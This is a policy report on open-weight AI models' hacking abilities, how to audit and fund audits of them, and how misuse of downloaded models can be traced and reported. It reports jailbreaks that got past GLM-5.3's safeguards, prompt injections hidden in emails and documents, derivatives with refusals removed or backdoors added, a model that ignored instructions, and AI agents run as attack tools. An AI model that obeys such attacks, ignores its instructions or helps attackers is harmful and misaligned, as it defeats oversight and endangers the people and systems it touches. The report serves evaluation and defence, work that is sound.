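The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used published tricks to get round its refusals. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks with no stated criminal purpose. None of 31 known attacks hijacked it through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents, although CAISI's custom attacks worked better against it than against American closed models.

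Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports the company's own ExploitBench score of 54.4%, more than double that of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Z.AI used different software to run the test, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. However, Z.AI's score for GLM-5.2 must have been below 27.2%, which is not far from CAISI's figures for that model. This suggests that Z.AI's set-up did not greatly inflate its scores.

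Outside testers have since confirmed the jump in GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in an evaluation published on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The private testing company Irregular ran 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers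 say* (2026).

UK AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would match the big advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 matched at least part of that advance within four months.

### Why the estimates of the gap differ

Private research groups have also estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026) use Epoch AI's general capability index in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Barry uses an Epoch AI hacking index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That index combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well models build exploits. The Decoder reports an estimate by Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long their hacking tasks would take a human.

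| Source | What it compares | Subject | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with closed models | Hacking | 4–7 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro with American models | Five subjects | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models | Four subjects | About 6 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Leading open and closed models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 with closed models | Hacking | 6–7 |
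| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open and closed models | Hacking | 5.7 |

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while the other sources compare open models with closed ones, regardless of country. A strong American open model would therefore count towards the American lead in CAISI's comparison.

Estimates of the same model's lag can differ because a model can catch up on one benchmark and still trail on the average of fifteen. Z.AI's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3, which launched in August, is close to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced four months earlier, in April. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months, which would put GLM-5.3 level with models from January or February.

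Converting scores into months is also a problem because progress is uneven. On CAISI's scale, the frontier rose by 261 points in the 11 weeks between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, more than the gap between V4 and Opus 4.6. Similarly, Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about the same amount, yet OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

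The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives the open model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Averaging over several models reduces this uncertainty, which is one reason to trust Epoch AI's average more than a date attached to any single release.

*How far behind are open models?* identifies a bias in methods that record when a model first passes a given score. The first model to pass tends to have been a little lucky, and closed models may benefit more from this because testers often run more of them. The essay also discusses which date to assign to a gap. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, but that figure could describe the gap when o1-preview appeared or the gap when R1 caught up, which differ if the gap is changing.

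Four to seven months is a reasonable working estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. A change of a month or two is weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, while UK AISI's estimate for hacking fell over a similar period.

### The gap that attackers face

For these figures, CAISI switched off the closed American models' filters before measuring ability. Customers can't do that, so an attacker may get more help from an open model that is six months behind than from the best closed one.

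Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in their simulations. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits from that comparison. The result for GLM-5.3 is easier to accept because CAISI and UK AISI had also bypassed the safeguards of earlier open models with little difficulty. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3's abilities too.

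### What the public tests leave out

Biology is the most serious gap in these tests. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 recorded whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave long, useless instructions would look worse than one that refused. UK AISI's study covered only hacking. Officials may have tested open models for help with biological weapons in private, but no government has published figures comparable to OpenAI's results for gpt-oss. NIST's guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its users, is still a draft and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

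The test results are also lower bounds on what the models can do. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, even though it warned that users can remove them. In the Lyptus study, raising the token limit from two million to ten million lengthened the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete from 3.1 hours of human work to 10.5. The gap between open and closed models may be more stable than the scores, because each open model still matched the same closed ones when UK AISI repeated its comparison with 20 times as many tokens and a larger set of tasks.

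Neither body has published a test of a derivative model. Their evaluations also do not check a developer's conduct, such as whether Z.AI acted on its own testers' findings before it released GLM-5.3.

The open models that NIST's list of the centre's work names as subjects of evaluations are all Chinese. Among American open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss appears only as a comparison in the Kimi K2 Thinking results, and Meta's Muse Spark Open is not on the list. The list continues after the centre was renamed, but the latest model evaluation on it is of GLM-5.3.

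## Who should audit open models, and who should pay

"Audit" can mean testing a model like GLM-5.3 or checking how its developer behaved. The two jobs need different access, and there is a reasonable case for giving them to different auditors and funding them differently.

### Three jobs called an audit

An auditor tests a model by running it and recording what it can do, and checks a developer's claims by comparing the company's public statements with the evidence behind them. An inspection of the developer's practices covers how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous, who can stop a release, and how well staff guard the model's files.

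Once Alder, the hypothetical developer, publishes the weights, anyone can test the model and check a few of Alder's claims, such as the model's hacking score. Checking the other claims, or how Alder decided to publish, requires Alder's records.

Inspecting an open developer's security matters before the release, because a thief who copied the weights in April would make them public before the red team had finished. After the release, anyone can download the weights for free, but Alder must still guard the copy it trained to obey harmful requests.

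*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. A test that relies only on published weights would not qualify, however good it was. The paper's definition of a frontier model is broad enough to include anything up to a year behind the best, so the leading open models fall well within it.

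They also want auditors to examine whole companies, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. An auditor who looked only at Muse Spark Open, for example, would learn little about how Meta decides which models to publish and which to keep closed.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and can mainly describe one system. At the higher levels, the auditor makes fewer assumptions and examines more of the company.

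AAL-1 corresponds to the best current audits, and the researchers recommend it as a baseline for all frontier models. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more of the company's private information, relies less on its statements and assesses risk across the company. The researchers consider AAL-2 a realistic near-term goal for the developers closest to the frontier. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change the audit's conclusion.

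When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can compare files to check that customers get the same model the auditor tested. An auditor of a closed model has to take this on trust. But the weights don't include the private information that AAL-2 requires, so an open developer that keeps its records private cannot reach that level, however many people test its model.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, which could happen within days for a closed service. A test of published weights lasts longer in one respect, because the file never changes. But an accurate certificate for Alder's model would cover little more than the original weights, tested with the tools available in May.

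### What published weights give an auditor

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels to fill this gap in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
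|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: see everything inside the model and train it further | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

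Under the code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the researchers match their levels to these three meanings in that order.

A model with published weights automatically meets the AL3 standard for model access. But many open developers publish so little information about their models that an auditor would be at AL1 for information. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a third part of access. Nobody can set a deadline for testing a downloaded model, whereas Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

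All of this comes after publication. Before then, an open developer can restrict access as tightly as a closed one, although it has less reason to. Companies worry that evaluators will leak the weights or work out a model's design, but neither matters much if the company plans to publish both soon. Some concerns remain, because a leaked copy without refusals would be dangerous and a small team may have nobody free to support outside evaluators. Even so, the researchers suggest AL3 when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. Publishing weights near the frontier ought to be such a case, so white-box access before release seems a fair request.

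### The case for public money

Suppose a good test of Alder's model costs $250,000, and the result is worth $1,000 to each of 1,000 water companies because it shows them what to defend against. The test is worth $1 million to them together, but no single company will buy it. Each would rather wait for another to pay and read the result for free. Economists call such a result a public good, and the usual argument for spending taxes on something is that it is a public good.

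Developers of closed models can cover the cost of an audit by raising their prices, but developers of open models often can't because they release them for free.

An auditor who depends on the developer for fees also has a conflict of interest, since a harsh report may lose them the next contract. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 comparison of auditing in other industries, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the company they audit to be lenient for this reason. They mention the Enron scandal, in which financial auditors withheld information. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors but want researchers to look urgently for ways of paying them that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit.

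Some developers won't commission an audit at all. Unless a government or a charity pays, it is hard to see who would test how useful a Chinese open model is to American or British attackers.

### The case against

Politics is the most obvious danger at the moment. The US government hired a director for the American centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) in April 2026 and dismissed that person within days (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has been filling in.

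Former officials told the Associated Press (in a story carried by ABC News) that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there, under the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross. Some critics fear that officials will now soften findings to suit the industry, while others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

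CAISI still seems to publish some of its research, although ABC News says that it has stopped and that Congress began asking why in August. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, and NIST has since listed draft guidance on measuring uplift and advice on handling incidents during training and testing. A government auditor need not worry about losing a client, but CAISI's focus on Chinese open models suggests that it may favour its own country's developers.

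Governments also find it hard to hire. Stein and colleagues rate public bodies as inflexible with resources, and note that shortages of staff, skills and access have already held back official audits of AI. UK AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch because they already had the people and the tests. An agency that first had to hire a biologist would have taken months longer.

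The last objection is that public audits subsidise the firms that create the risk. If taxpayers pay to test Muse Spark Open, Meta saves the cost and can show the result to customers. This is a good argument against publicly funding audits of Meta's models, but it is weak when the developer is a university. OpenAI's call for policymakers to give the centre more money and support may be relevant here. The company may want a competent tester, but it would also prefer not to pay for one.

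Companies can gain influence over public bodies without giving them cash. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to audit models. But an auditor of closed models could come to rely on similar favours, which testers of published models don't need.

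### What nine other industries suggest

Stein and colleagues examined nine auditing regimes, nearly all American. The regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms in Europe, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each, they rated features such as how severe and uncertain the risk is, how hard it is to check a firm's claims, how sensitive the information is, and how many firms there are. They then compared these ratings with who did the auditing.

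Governments do more of the auditing themselves where the danger is high and a few firms dominate the market. At nuclear plants, public bodies and plant staff both collect the cybersecurity evidence, and the public bodies judge it. Radio devices are too numerous for that and rarely hurt anyone, so private auditors do most of the checking.

The researchers describe who audits whom, but they did not measure whether the audits succeeded. They assume that a regime works better when the auditor suits the industry. Some of their measures are also rough. For example, they gauge public concern by the number of Google News results. So the study is better evidence of what governments have found workable than of what has prevented accidents.

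For AI, they recommend that public bodies, or specialists those bodies appoint, take a direct part in in-depth tests for critical dangers. Private auditors under public supervision could inspect companies' governance and most of their security, and run simple benchmarks.

One reason to use public auditors is that deep access to a closed model exposes sensitive information. This reason is weaker for open models, because a university laboratory can inspect public weights as freely as a government can, though it may still need to keep a working attack secret. There are also far more open models, counting derivatives, than any public body could test. Both points favour a larger role for private and academic testers than Stein and colleagues give them. A public body seems most useful for auditing a powerful model before its release, when its weights are still secret and a mistaken release would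 be permanent.

According to the study, public bodies in aviation, medicine and several other fields learned from years of access to firms' information and wrote clearer guidelines before they let private auditors take over some of the work. Tests of AI models are not yet that standardised, so handing the deep tests to a private market now would probably be premature.

### Budgets and staff

DSIT (2025), the British department for science and technology, budgeted £66 million for UK AISI in 2025–26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029–30, enough to maintain its current work. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, that would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year. According to DSIT, UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models.

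CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the centre's budget as $11 million and the administration's request for 2027 as $28 million. It lists the promotion of American AI and "marketplace dominance" among the purposes, along with testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. Kratsios told a congressional hearing in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

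Comparable figures are hard to establish for the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The office also works differently, because EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate the risks themselves. It can leave much of the testing, and the cost, to them.

Stein and colleagues estimated that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditing staff if the government did the critical work itself. They based the estimate on an American industry worth $25 billion in 2024 and called it a rough first attempt. UK AISI is close to having that many staff, but CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is too small for it to come close.

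### What one test costs

UK AISI used GLM-5.2 to attack a simulated network ten times, at an estimated $46 per attempt. Almost anyone could afford the total of about $460, but paying the people who design the test, run it and interpret the results costs far more.

Stein and colleagues think gathering evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. They cite a salary of $122,000 for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst. The other figures here are assumptions: that overheads double the cost of each person to $244,000 a year, that the work takes four weeks, and that five engineers spend six months building the simulated network, which the institute then uses on 30 models.

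| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10 × $46 | $460 |
| Staff | 12 × $244,000 × 4/52 | $225,000 |
| Share of building the test | 5 × $244,000 × ½ ÷ 30 | $20,000 |
| Total | | About $245,000 |

Computing accounts for about 0.2% of the total. A team of three would cut the total to about $77,000, and computing would still be less than 1% of it.

Public testers should therefore usually buy more attempts. Ten runs give only a very rough estimate of a success rate. Four hundred runs would cost about $18,400 and would measure a 10% rate to within about three percentage points. Someone would have to check the extra logs, but the gain in precision is large for the price.

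Worst-case training is the exception. An auditor who repeated OpenAI's work on gpt-oss in full might spend more on machines than on people.

At $245,000 per test, CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 40 tests a year if it spent the money on nothing else, enough to examine 13 models for three dangers each. Paskov and colleagues counted 37 families of open models over 16 months, or about 28 a year. Testing one model from each family for three dangers would cost about $21 million a year, which is more than the centre has but less than the administration has requested.

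Not every model needs the full set of tests. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with cheap tests and going further only if the results are worrying or unclear. Several of them work for the European AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. One example they give is HonestCyberEval, a test that points a model to the faulty lines in a program. A model that can't exploit a flaw even with that help is unlikely to find and exploit one in real-world conditions. If the model succeeds, the auditor moves on to harder and more expensive tests. If a quarter of the model families got that far, the full tests would cost about $5 million a year. An auditor testing an open model would have to remove its refusals before the cheap test.

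Mougan and colleagues also separate the cost of developing a test from the cost of running it, which suggests that public money should go first to development. Once a government has built a good simulated network, it can lend the network to approved testers, who then pay only to run it. The testers would have to keep the network's details secret from developers.

### Five ways to organise and pay for audits

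| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Does it work if a foreign developer refuses to take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing body | Taxpayers | Government | Yes, after the weights are public |
| Grants and contracts | Taxpayers | Government | Yes, after the weights are public |
| Levy | Large developers | A regulator | Yes, but the developer may not pay its share |
| Accredited private auditors | The developer under audit | Usually the developer | No |
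| Government purchasing | The agency or the seller | The agency | Only if agencies want the model |

A public testing body can keep experts and secret tests ready for the next launch, but it needs the developer's consent to test a model before release. NIST describes agreements under which developers let CAISI evaluate unreleased models, and a developer can decline to sign one.

Grants and contracts bring in people who would never join the civil service. UK AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. One grant of that size would roughly cover the test costed above. Grants suit researchers with new ideas, but contracts are better for repeating a known test on another model, which is much of auditing. Stein and colleagues suggest governments keep a pool of accredited outside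 experts and agree terms with them in advance, so that the experts can start quickly when several models appear at once.

A levy would make large developers pay into a common fund that a regulator would use to hire testers. Developers would still pay for audits but could no longer choose a lenient auditor, and taxpayers would not be subsidising companies such as Meta. The American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies is a partial precedent, as it gets most of its money from fees on those companies and on brokers. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to supervise AI auditors, though they don't propose that it audit developers itself. If ten large developers shared the $21 million bill, each would pay about $2 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

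A levy on revenue from models would fall mostly on closed developers, who would then be paying to test models their competitors give away. DeepSeek could ignore an American levy. The government could instead charge cloud companies that sell access to open models, since they earn money from those models and have offices in the United States. Either charge would need a new law, which most of the other arrangements would not.

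Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit. To keep auditors honest, they propose accreditation, which the supervising body could withdraw, standard contracts that stop developers shopping for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. A private market could grow faster than a government agency, and a contract can oblige the developer to open its records. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in demand for such work. Illinois will require large developers to have independent audits from 2028, which should show fairly soon whether there are enough competent auditors.

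Private auditing suits companies that can afford it and have records worth inspecting, but not small open developers, because the fee could be more than they earn from the model. Having the regulator assign the auditor would also be better than letting the developer pick one from a list, because accredited auditors would still want to be hired again.

Governments can also use their power as customers. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, evaluate models for a shared platform called USAi, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require audits in government contracts, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence.

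This works well on a company that wants to sell to the government. A developer that gives its model away may have no government contract to lose, and an agency can download the weights. The agency would have more leverage over a cloud company that wanted to host an open model for it. The test could also become a formality, because GSA presents the partnership mainly as a way to help agencies adopt AI faster.

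A mix of public and private auditing seems best. A public body, funded by a levy if lawmakers can agree on one, would test the few open models near the frontier for critical dangers and run cheap screening tests on the rest. Accredited private auditors, assigned by the regulator, would check the claims and practices of the larger developers. Governments could begin the public testing now, since testing published weights requires no new powers.

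None of these arrangements would get an auditor into Z.AI's offices. CAISI, the American centre, is at least working on methods that would require a developer to reveal less. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research with a nonprofit on evaluations in which the data, the model or the test questions stay confidential. An open model's training data might need that protection, even though the model itself does not. An auditor could, for example, search the data for hazardous biology and see only the number of matches. Outsiders could also run CAISI's private benchmarks without seeing the questions, which would help settle doubts about CAISI's scores. Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools are still inefficient for very large computations and awkward to operate. The developer would also have to agree to take part.

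## Whether harm done with downloaded models can be noticed and reported

Governments can collect incident reports without a developer's consent, which makes reports useful where auditors lack access. But somebody first has to notice the harm and connect it to a model. This is hard when the model runs on an attacker's own machine, because the developer has no logs to search.

### Why collect reports

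Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that users can report flaws developers missed, particularly in settings nobody considered during development. Suppose a clinic adapts the model from Alder, the hypothetical developer, to summarise patients' notes, and the summaries start leaving out allergies. Alder's red team focused on pump controllers and never looked for this, but a nurse might notice it within a week.

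Reports also show which feared harms are happening. Casper and co-authors cite findings that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The worst-case tests of gpt-oss and Inkling concentrated on weapons and hacking, so a regulator who read only those tests would not learn this.

Reporting an attack quickly can also protect other potential victims. If one water company describes how an intruder reached its pumps, other companies with the same controller can disconnect theirs from the internet the same day. Such warnings matter more when the intruder used an open model, because its developer can't ban the intruder from using it.

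For a harm as severe as a pandemic, the first report would come far too late, so few people propose relying on reports alone.

### One attack, followed back to its source

Alder publishes its model on 1 June. Ten days later, someone using a false name uploads a version that no longer refuses requests. In July a second person merges that version with another open model that is good at programming, compresses the result to fit cheaper hardware, and uploads it as "PipeWizard" with an empty description. In August an attacker downloads PipeWizard, rents a server with a stolen credit card, and connects the model to hacking software. In September the attacker enters the water company's network.

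| Party | What it could know | What it usually couldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Water company | Odd logins, the commands that reached its pumps, and where they came from | Whether a person, a simple program or an AI model sent them |
| Investigator | The methods used, traces of the hacking software, and the model files if the server is still intact | Who made the model, and from what |
| Cloud provider | The account, the payment, the hours of computing and the volume of traffic | What the customer ran on the machine |
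| Hosting platform | Who uploaded PipeWizard, when, and how often people downloaded it | Which download led to the attack, or which models PipeWizard came from |
| Alder | Its original weights and what its red team found | That the attack happened at all, unless someone tells it |

Investigators can fail to connect an attack to the model behind it. A command to open a valve looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it, so the water company may never learn from its records alone that the intruder used AI. The best evidence is on the rented server, but the cloud provider may wipe that machine for its next customer once the intruder's payment card is declined. An attacker who owned a powerful enough computer would not have rented a server.

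In this case the investigators are lucky because the provider has kept a copy of the disk, which gives them PipeWizard. But nothing in PipeWizard's name or description links it to Alder, so this is a second point at which tracing can fail.

Even a complete trail might not show that Alder's model caused the harm. Casper and co-authors warn that anyone who modifies an open model can introduce harmful behaviour, including hidden backdoors. PipeWizard's information about pump controllers might also have come from its other parent model. Somebody would have to give PipeWizard and both parent models the same task to find out.

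Developers of closed models can trace misuse much more easily because they have logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* describes how Anthropic documented a state-sponsored group that had turned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into an autonomous attack platform. Nobody can write a comparable report about a downloaded model.

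Accidental harm is easier to trace than criminal misuse. A clinic that uses a downloaded model to write summaries knows which model it installed, has no reason to hide it, and can keep logs and check samples of the summaries. NIST's AI 800-4, published in March 2026, uses practitioner workshops and a systematic literature review to identify current practices and challenges in monitoring AI systems after deployment. Whoever runs an open model is responsible for monitoring it, and a small clinic may have nobody with the time or training to do so.

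### Tracing a derivative to its parents

Investigators who have PipeWizard's files can look for its parent model by comparing its weights with those of well-known models. Further training usually changes each weight only a little, so a derivative's weights remain closely correlated with its parent's. The weights of two models trained separately from different random starting points are almost uncorrelated. Most derivatives come from a few dozen families, so the investigators would not need to check every model on the internet.

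This method finds a less clear match when a model has been merged or compressed. Someone can also defeat a simple comparison by rearranging a model's internal units, which doesn't change its answers. A more careful comparison may still find the match. A model distilled from Alder's could inherit abilities without sharing any weights.

Investigators who can query a suspect model but can't see its weights can compare its answers to unusual questions with those of models it may be derived from. Developers can also add a signature before release by training a model to give a particular odd answer to a secret phrase. Later training may erase the signature, and anyone who learns the phrase and its answer could train an unrelated model to respond the same way to mislead investigators.

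One common way to watermark a model's text uses a secret rule that puts about half of the possible next words on a favoured list at each step. The software makes the model choose from that list more often, and a detector uses the same rule to count the favoured words. Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 of them. A count of 140 or more would occur by chance less than once in 100 million texts, so it is very strong evidence of a watermark. In 20 words, the same proportion is 14, and at least that many would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Many of the commands that a hacker sends to a victim are shorter than 20 words.

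Watermarks are also much easier to enforce on a closed service, because the company's own software adds them. Tse and colleagues point out that people can run an open model without that software, and can edit the model or train it further to remove labelling that the developer built into the weights. They warn that this makes incidents harder to attribute.

Ancestry tracing therefore looks more useful than watermarking for attacks like the one on the water company, but it requires a copy of the model, or at least a way to query it, and investigators will rarely have either.

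### From a form to a warning

Once the investigators know something about the model, they have to decide whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing ways to report flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many AI researchers did not know where to send a report. Those who found a flaw affecting several companies often had to fill in a different form for each.

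The team then built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a free, open-source form that can send one report to many recipients, and released the accompanying paper in June 2026. The paper also covers the system of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD has proposed a common reporting framework so that countries can compare incidents.

| System | Required fields | Total fields | Systems covered | Anonymous reports |
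|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | OpenAI's | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Anthropic's | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | Any | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, run by a nonprofit | 15 | 53 | Any | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Any | Yes |
| OECD | 7 | 29 | Any | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Any | Yes |

A reporting form needs to be short enough that people will fill it in and detailed enough that the recipient can act on it. The OECD and FLARE-AI both try to achieve this by requiring little information and making the rest optional. By the researchers' count, their forms also cover the widest range of information.

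Anyone, including victims, ordinary users and researchers, can file a report with FLARE-AI. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The water company's investigator would answer yes, yes and no, then answer questions about the harm and the attacker. The student who noticed the pump weakness in July, before anyone exploited it, would answer no to the first question and skip the part about harm.

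The recipient then triages the report, deciding how urgent it is and who should deal with it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the person accessed it, and where the person is, but most forms request only the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether the flaw is already public, but only two of the 12 forms have a field for this.

### Secrecy and protection

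In software security, a researcher usually tells the developer about a flaw privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. This works less well for open models because, although the delay gives careful users time to update, publication still helps anyone attacking a system that runs an old copy.

If the flaw is a dangerous ability, such as describing how to attack water pumps, the pumps' manufacturer and the water companies most need the details. The public version of the report can leave out the method.

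Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports of many unfixed flaws in one place creates a target for attackers. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default. A reporter can create and download a report and decide later whether to send it.

Reporters also need protection. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which protect the reporter but make it harder for the recipient to ask questions. Researchers who test a downloaded model are safer in one respect, because they don't need an account that the developer could close. They could still face legal threats, and Longpre and colleagues consider legal safe harbours essential for people who act in good faith. A water company has other reasons not to report, such as the risk of lawsuits and of worrying its customers.

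Reports about child sexual abuse material are a special case because possessing the evidence can be illegal. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on this to people who report incidents. FLARE-AI stops such a report at the first stage and directs the person to the proper authorities. Modified open models are the usual tools for making this material, so the lack of guidance elsewhere probably keeps a good deal of the harm done with open models from being reported.

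### Who receives the report

Eight of the 12 systems pass information to other organisations in some form, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. FLARE-AI lets the reporter choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. If the report names a model, FLARE-AI automatically adds that model's developer and other relevant recipients. It writes the report in a machine-readable format, so each recipient can load it into its own records. It does not format reports for regulators, so a company with a legal duty to report would have to prepare that report separately.

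For PipeWizard, the automatic list would depend on the ancestry given in the report. If the investigator entered only "PipeWizard", the form would not notify Alder or the makers of Alder's other derivatives. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the problem of flaws that spread through further training, which is the most important gap for open models.

Another gap is that the researchers consulted mainly North American and European organisations, and none of the developers on their list was Chinese, although many of the strongest open models are Chinese. CERT, MITRE and Hugging Face were among the organisations that helped to develop FLARE-AI. This support is promising, but nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

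### What a report on an open model should add

A report on an open model has to contain more than a report on a closed service, because whoever files it may be the only one with the information. For a closed service, the report can name the service and the date, and the developer can look up the rest.

| Extra field | What the investigator would enter | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | A fingerprint, meaning a short code computed from the files | Different files can have the same name |
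| Ancestry | Alder's model, the version without refusals, and the programming model | Shows which developers to tell and which other derivatives to check |
| Changes made | Removed refusals, merged, compressed | Helps testers find out where the problem began |
| Host | A server rented from a named cloud provider | Shows who may have logs |
| Surrounding software | The hacking program and the tools it gave the model | The model may be harmless without them |
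| Evidence | Model files recovered from the disk | Distinguishes proof from a guess |

Some records already contain part of this information. AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, has an entry on Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 that names the exact version, the developer and the host, Together AI. An automatic scanner tested whether the model could be made to leak data through web links, and the model passed on 184 of 256 attempts (71.9%). Naming the host matters because a hosting company may compress a model or add its own instructions, so another company's copy could score differently.

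### The UK cyber centre's account

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) by two technical specialists and an incident handler, described the use of open models in real attacks. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents in which attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally made for security testing that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step.

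The centre attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to these frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on someone else's machines. The centre named six frameworks and said Artex was getting the most attention. Artex was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

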